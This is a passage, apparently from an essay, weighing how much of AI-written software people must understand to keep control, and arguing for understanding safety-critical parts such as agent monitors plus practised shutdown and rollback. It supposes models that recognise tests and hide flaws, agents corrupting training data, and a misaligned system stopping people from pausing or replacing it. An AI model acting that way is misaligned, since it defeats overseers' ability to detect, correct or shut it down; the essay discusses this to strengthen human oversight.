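| Understand the safety-critical parts | Do this for the parts whose failure could cause serious harm | People may misjudge which parts are critical |
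| Verify, stop and rebuild | Check results, shut the system down and restore a safe version | Checks can miss a flaw, and stopping may come too late |

Requiring people to understand everything would offer the most protection, but it would rule out most modern software and every frontier model. It would also waste effort, because engineers would spend time learning how an internal web page chooses its colours when they could be studying the program that monitors agents.

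Under the standard that people must be able to verify, stop and rebuild a system, they would treat much of it as programmers treat a compiler. This standard suits code with a clear specification and failures that are easy to reverse. Good controls of this kind would have limited Knight Capital's losses.

Stopping a system or restoring an earlier version works less well against the kinds of flaws that the catastrophic-risk argument is about. A company stops a system only if it notices something wrong, and a model that recognises tests may show no sign of a problem. To restore a safe version, people have to know when the flaw appeared. If an agent corrupted the training data a year ago, last month's model may have the same problem. Lermen adds that a misaligned system far more capable than people might prevent them from pausing or replacing it. Well before systems are that capable, a company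 might find it too expensive to stop agents that maintain all its code.

The most defensible minimum is for frontier developers to understand the safety-critical parts, because people's limited time then goes where mistakes would do the most harm. This may be feasible, but only if those parts stay small. At Anthropic's reported rate of output, an engineer who spent 16 hours a week on review, at the speed of Google's reviewers in 2016, could read about 11% of the code. Developers therefore have a reason to separate the critical parts from the rest and change them slowly.

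Companies will sometimes misjudge which parts are critical, as Boeing did, so they also need to be able to stop and rebuild. They could practise by shutting off the agents for a day or having people restore an older version of the training pipeline from its records. People should prioritise understanding the programs that monitor agents, cut off their access and preserve clean copies of data and models, because everyone will depend on these programs when another part turns out to be more dangerous than it looked.
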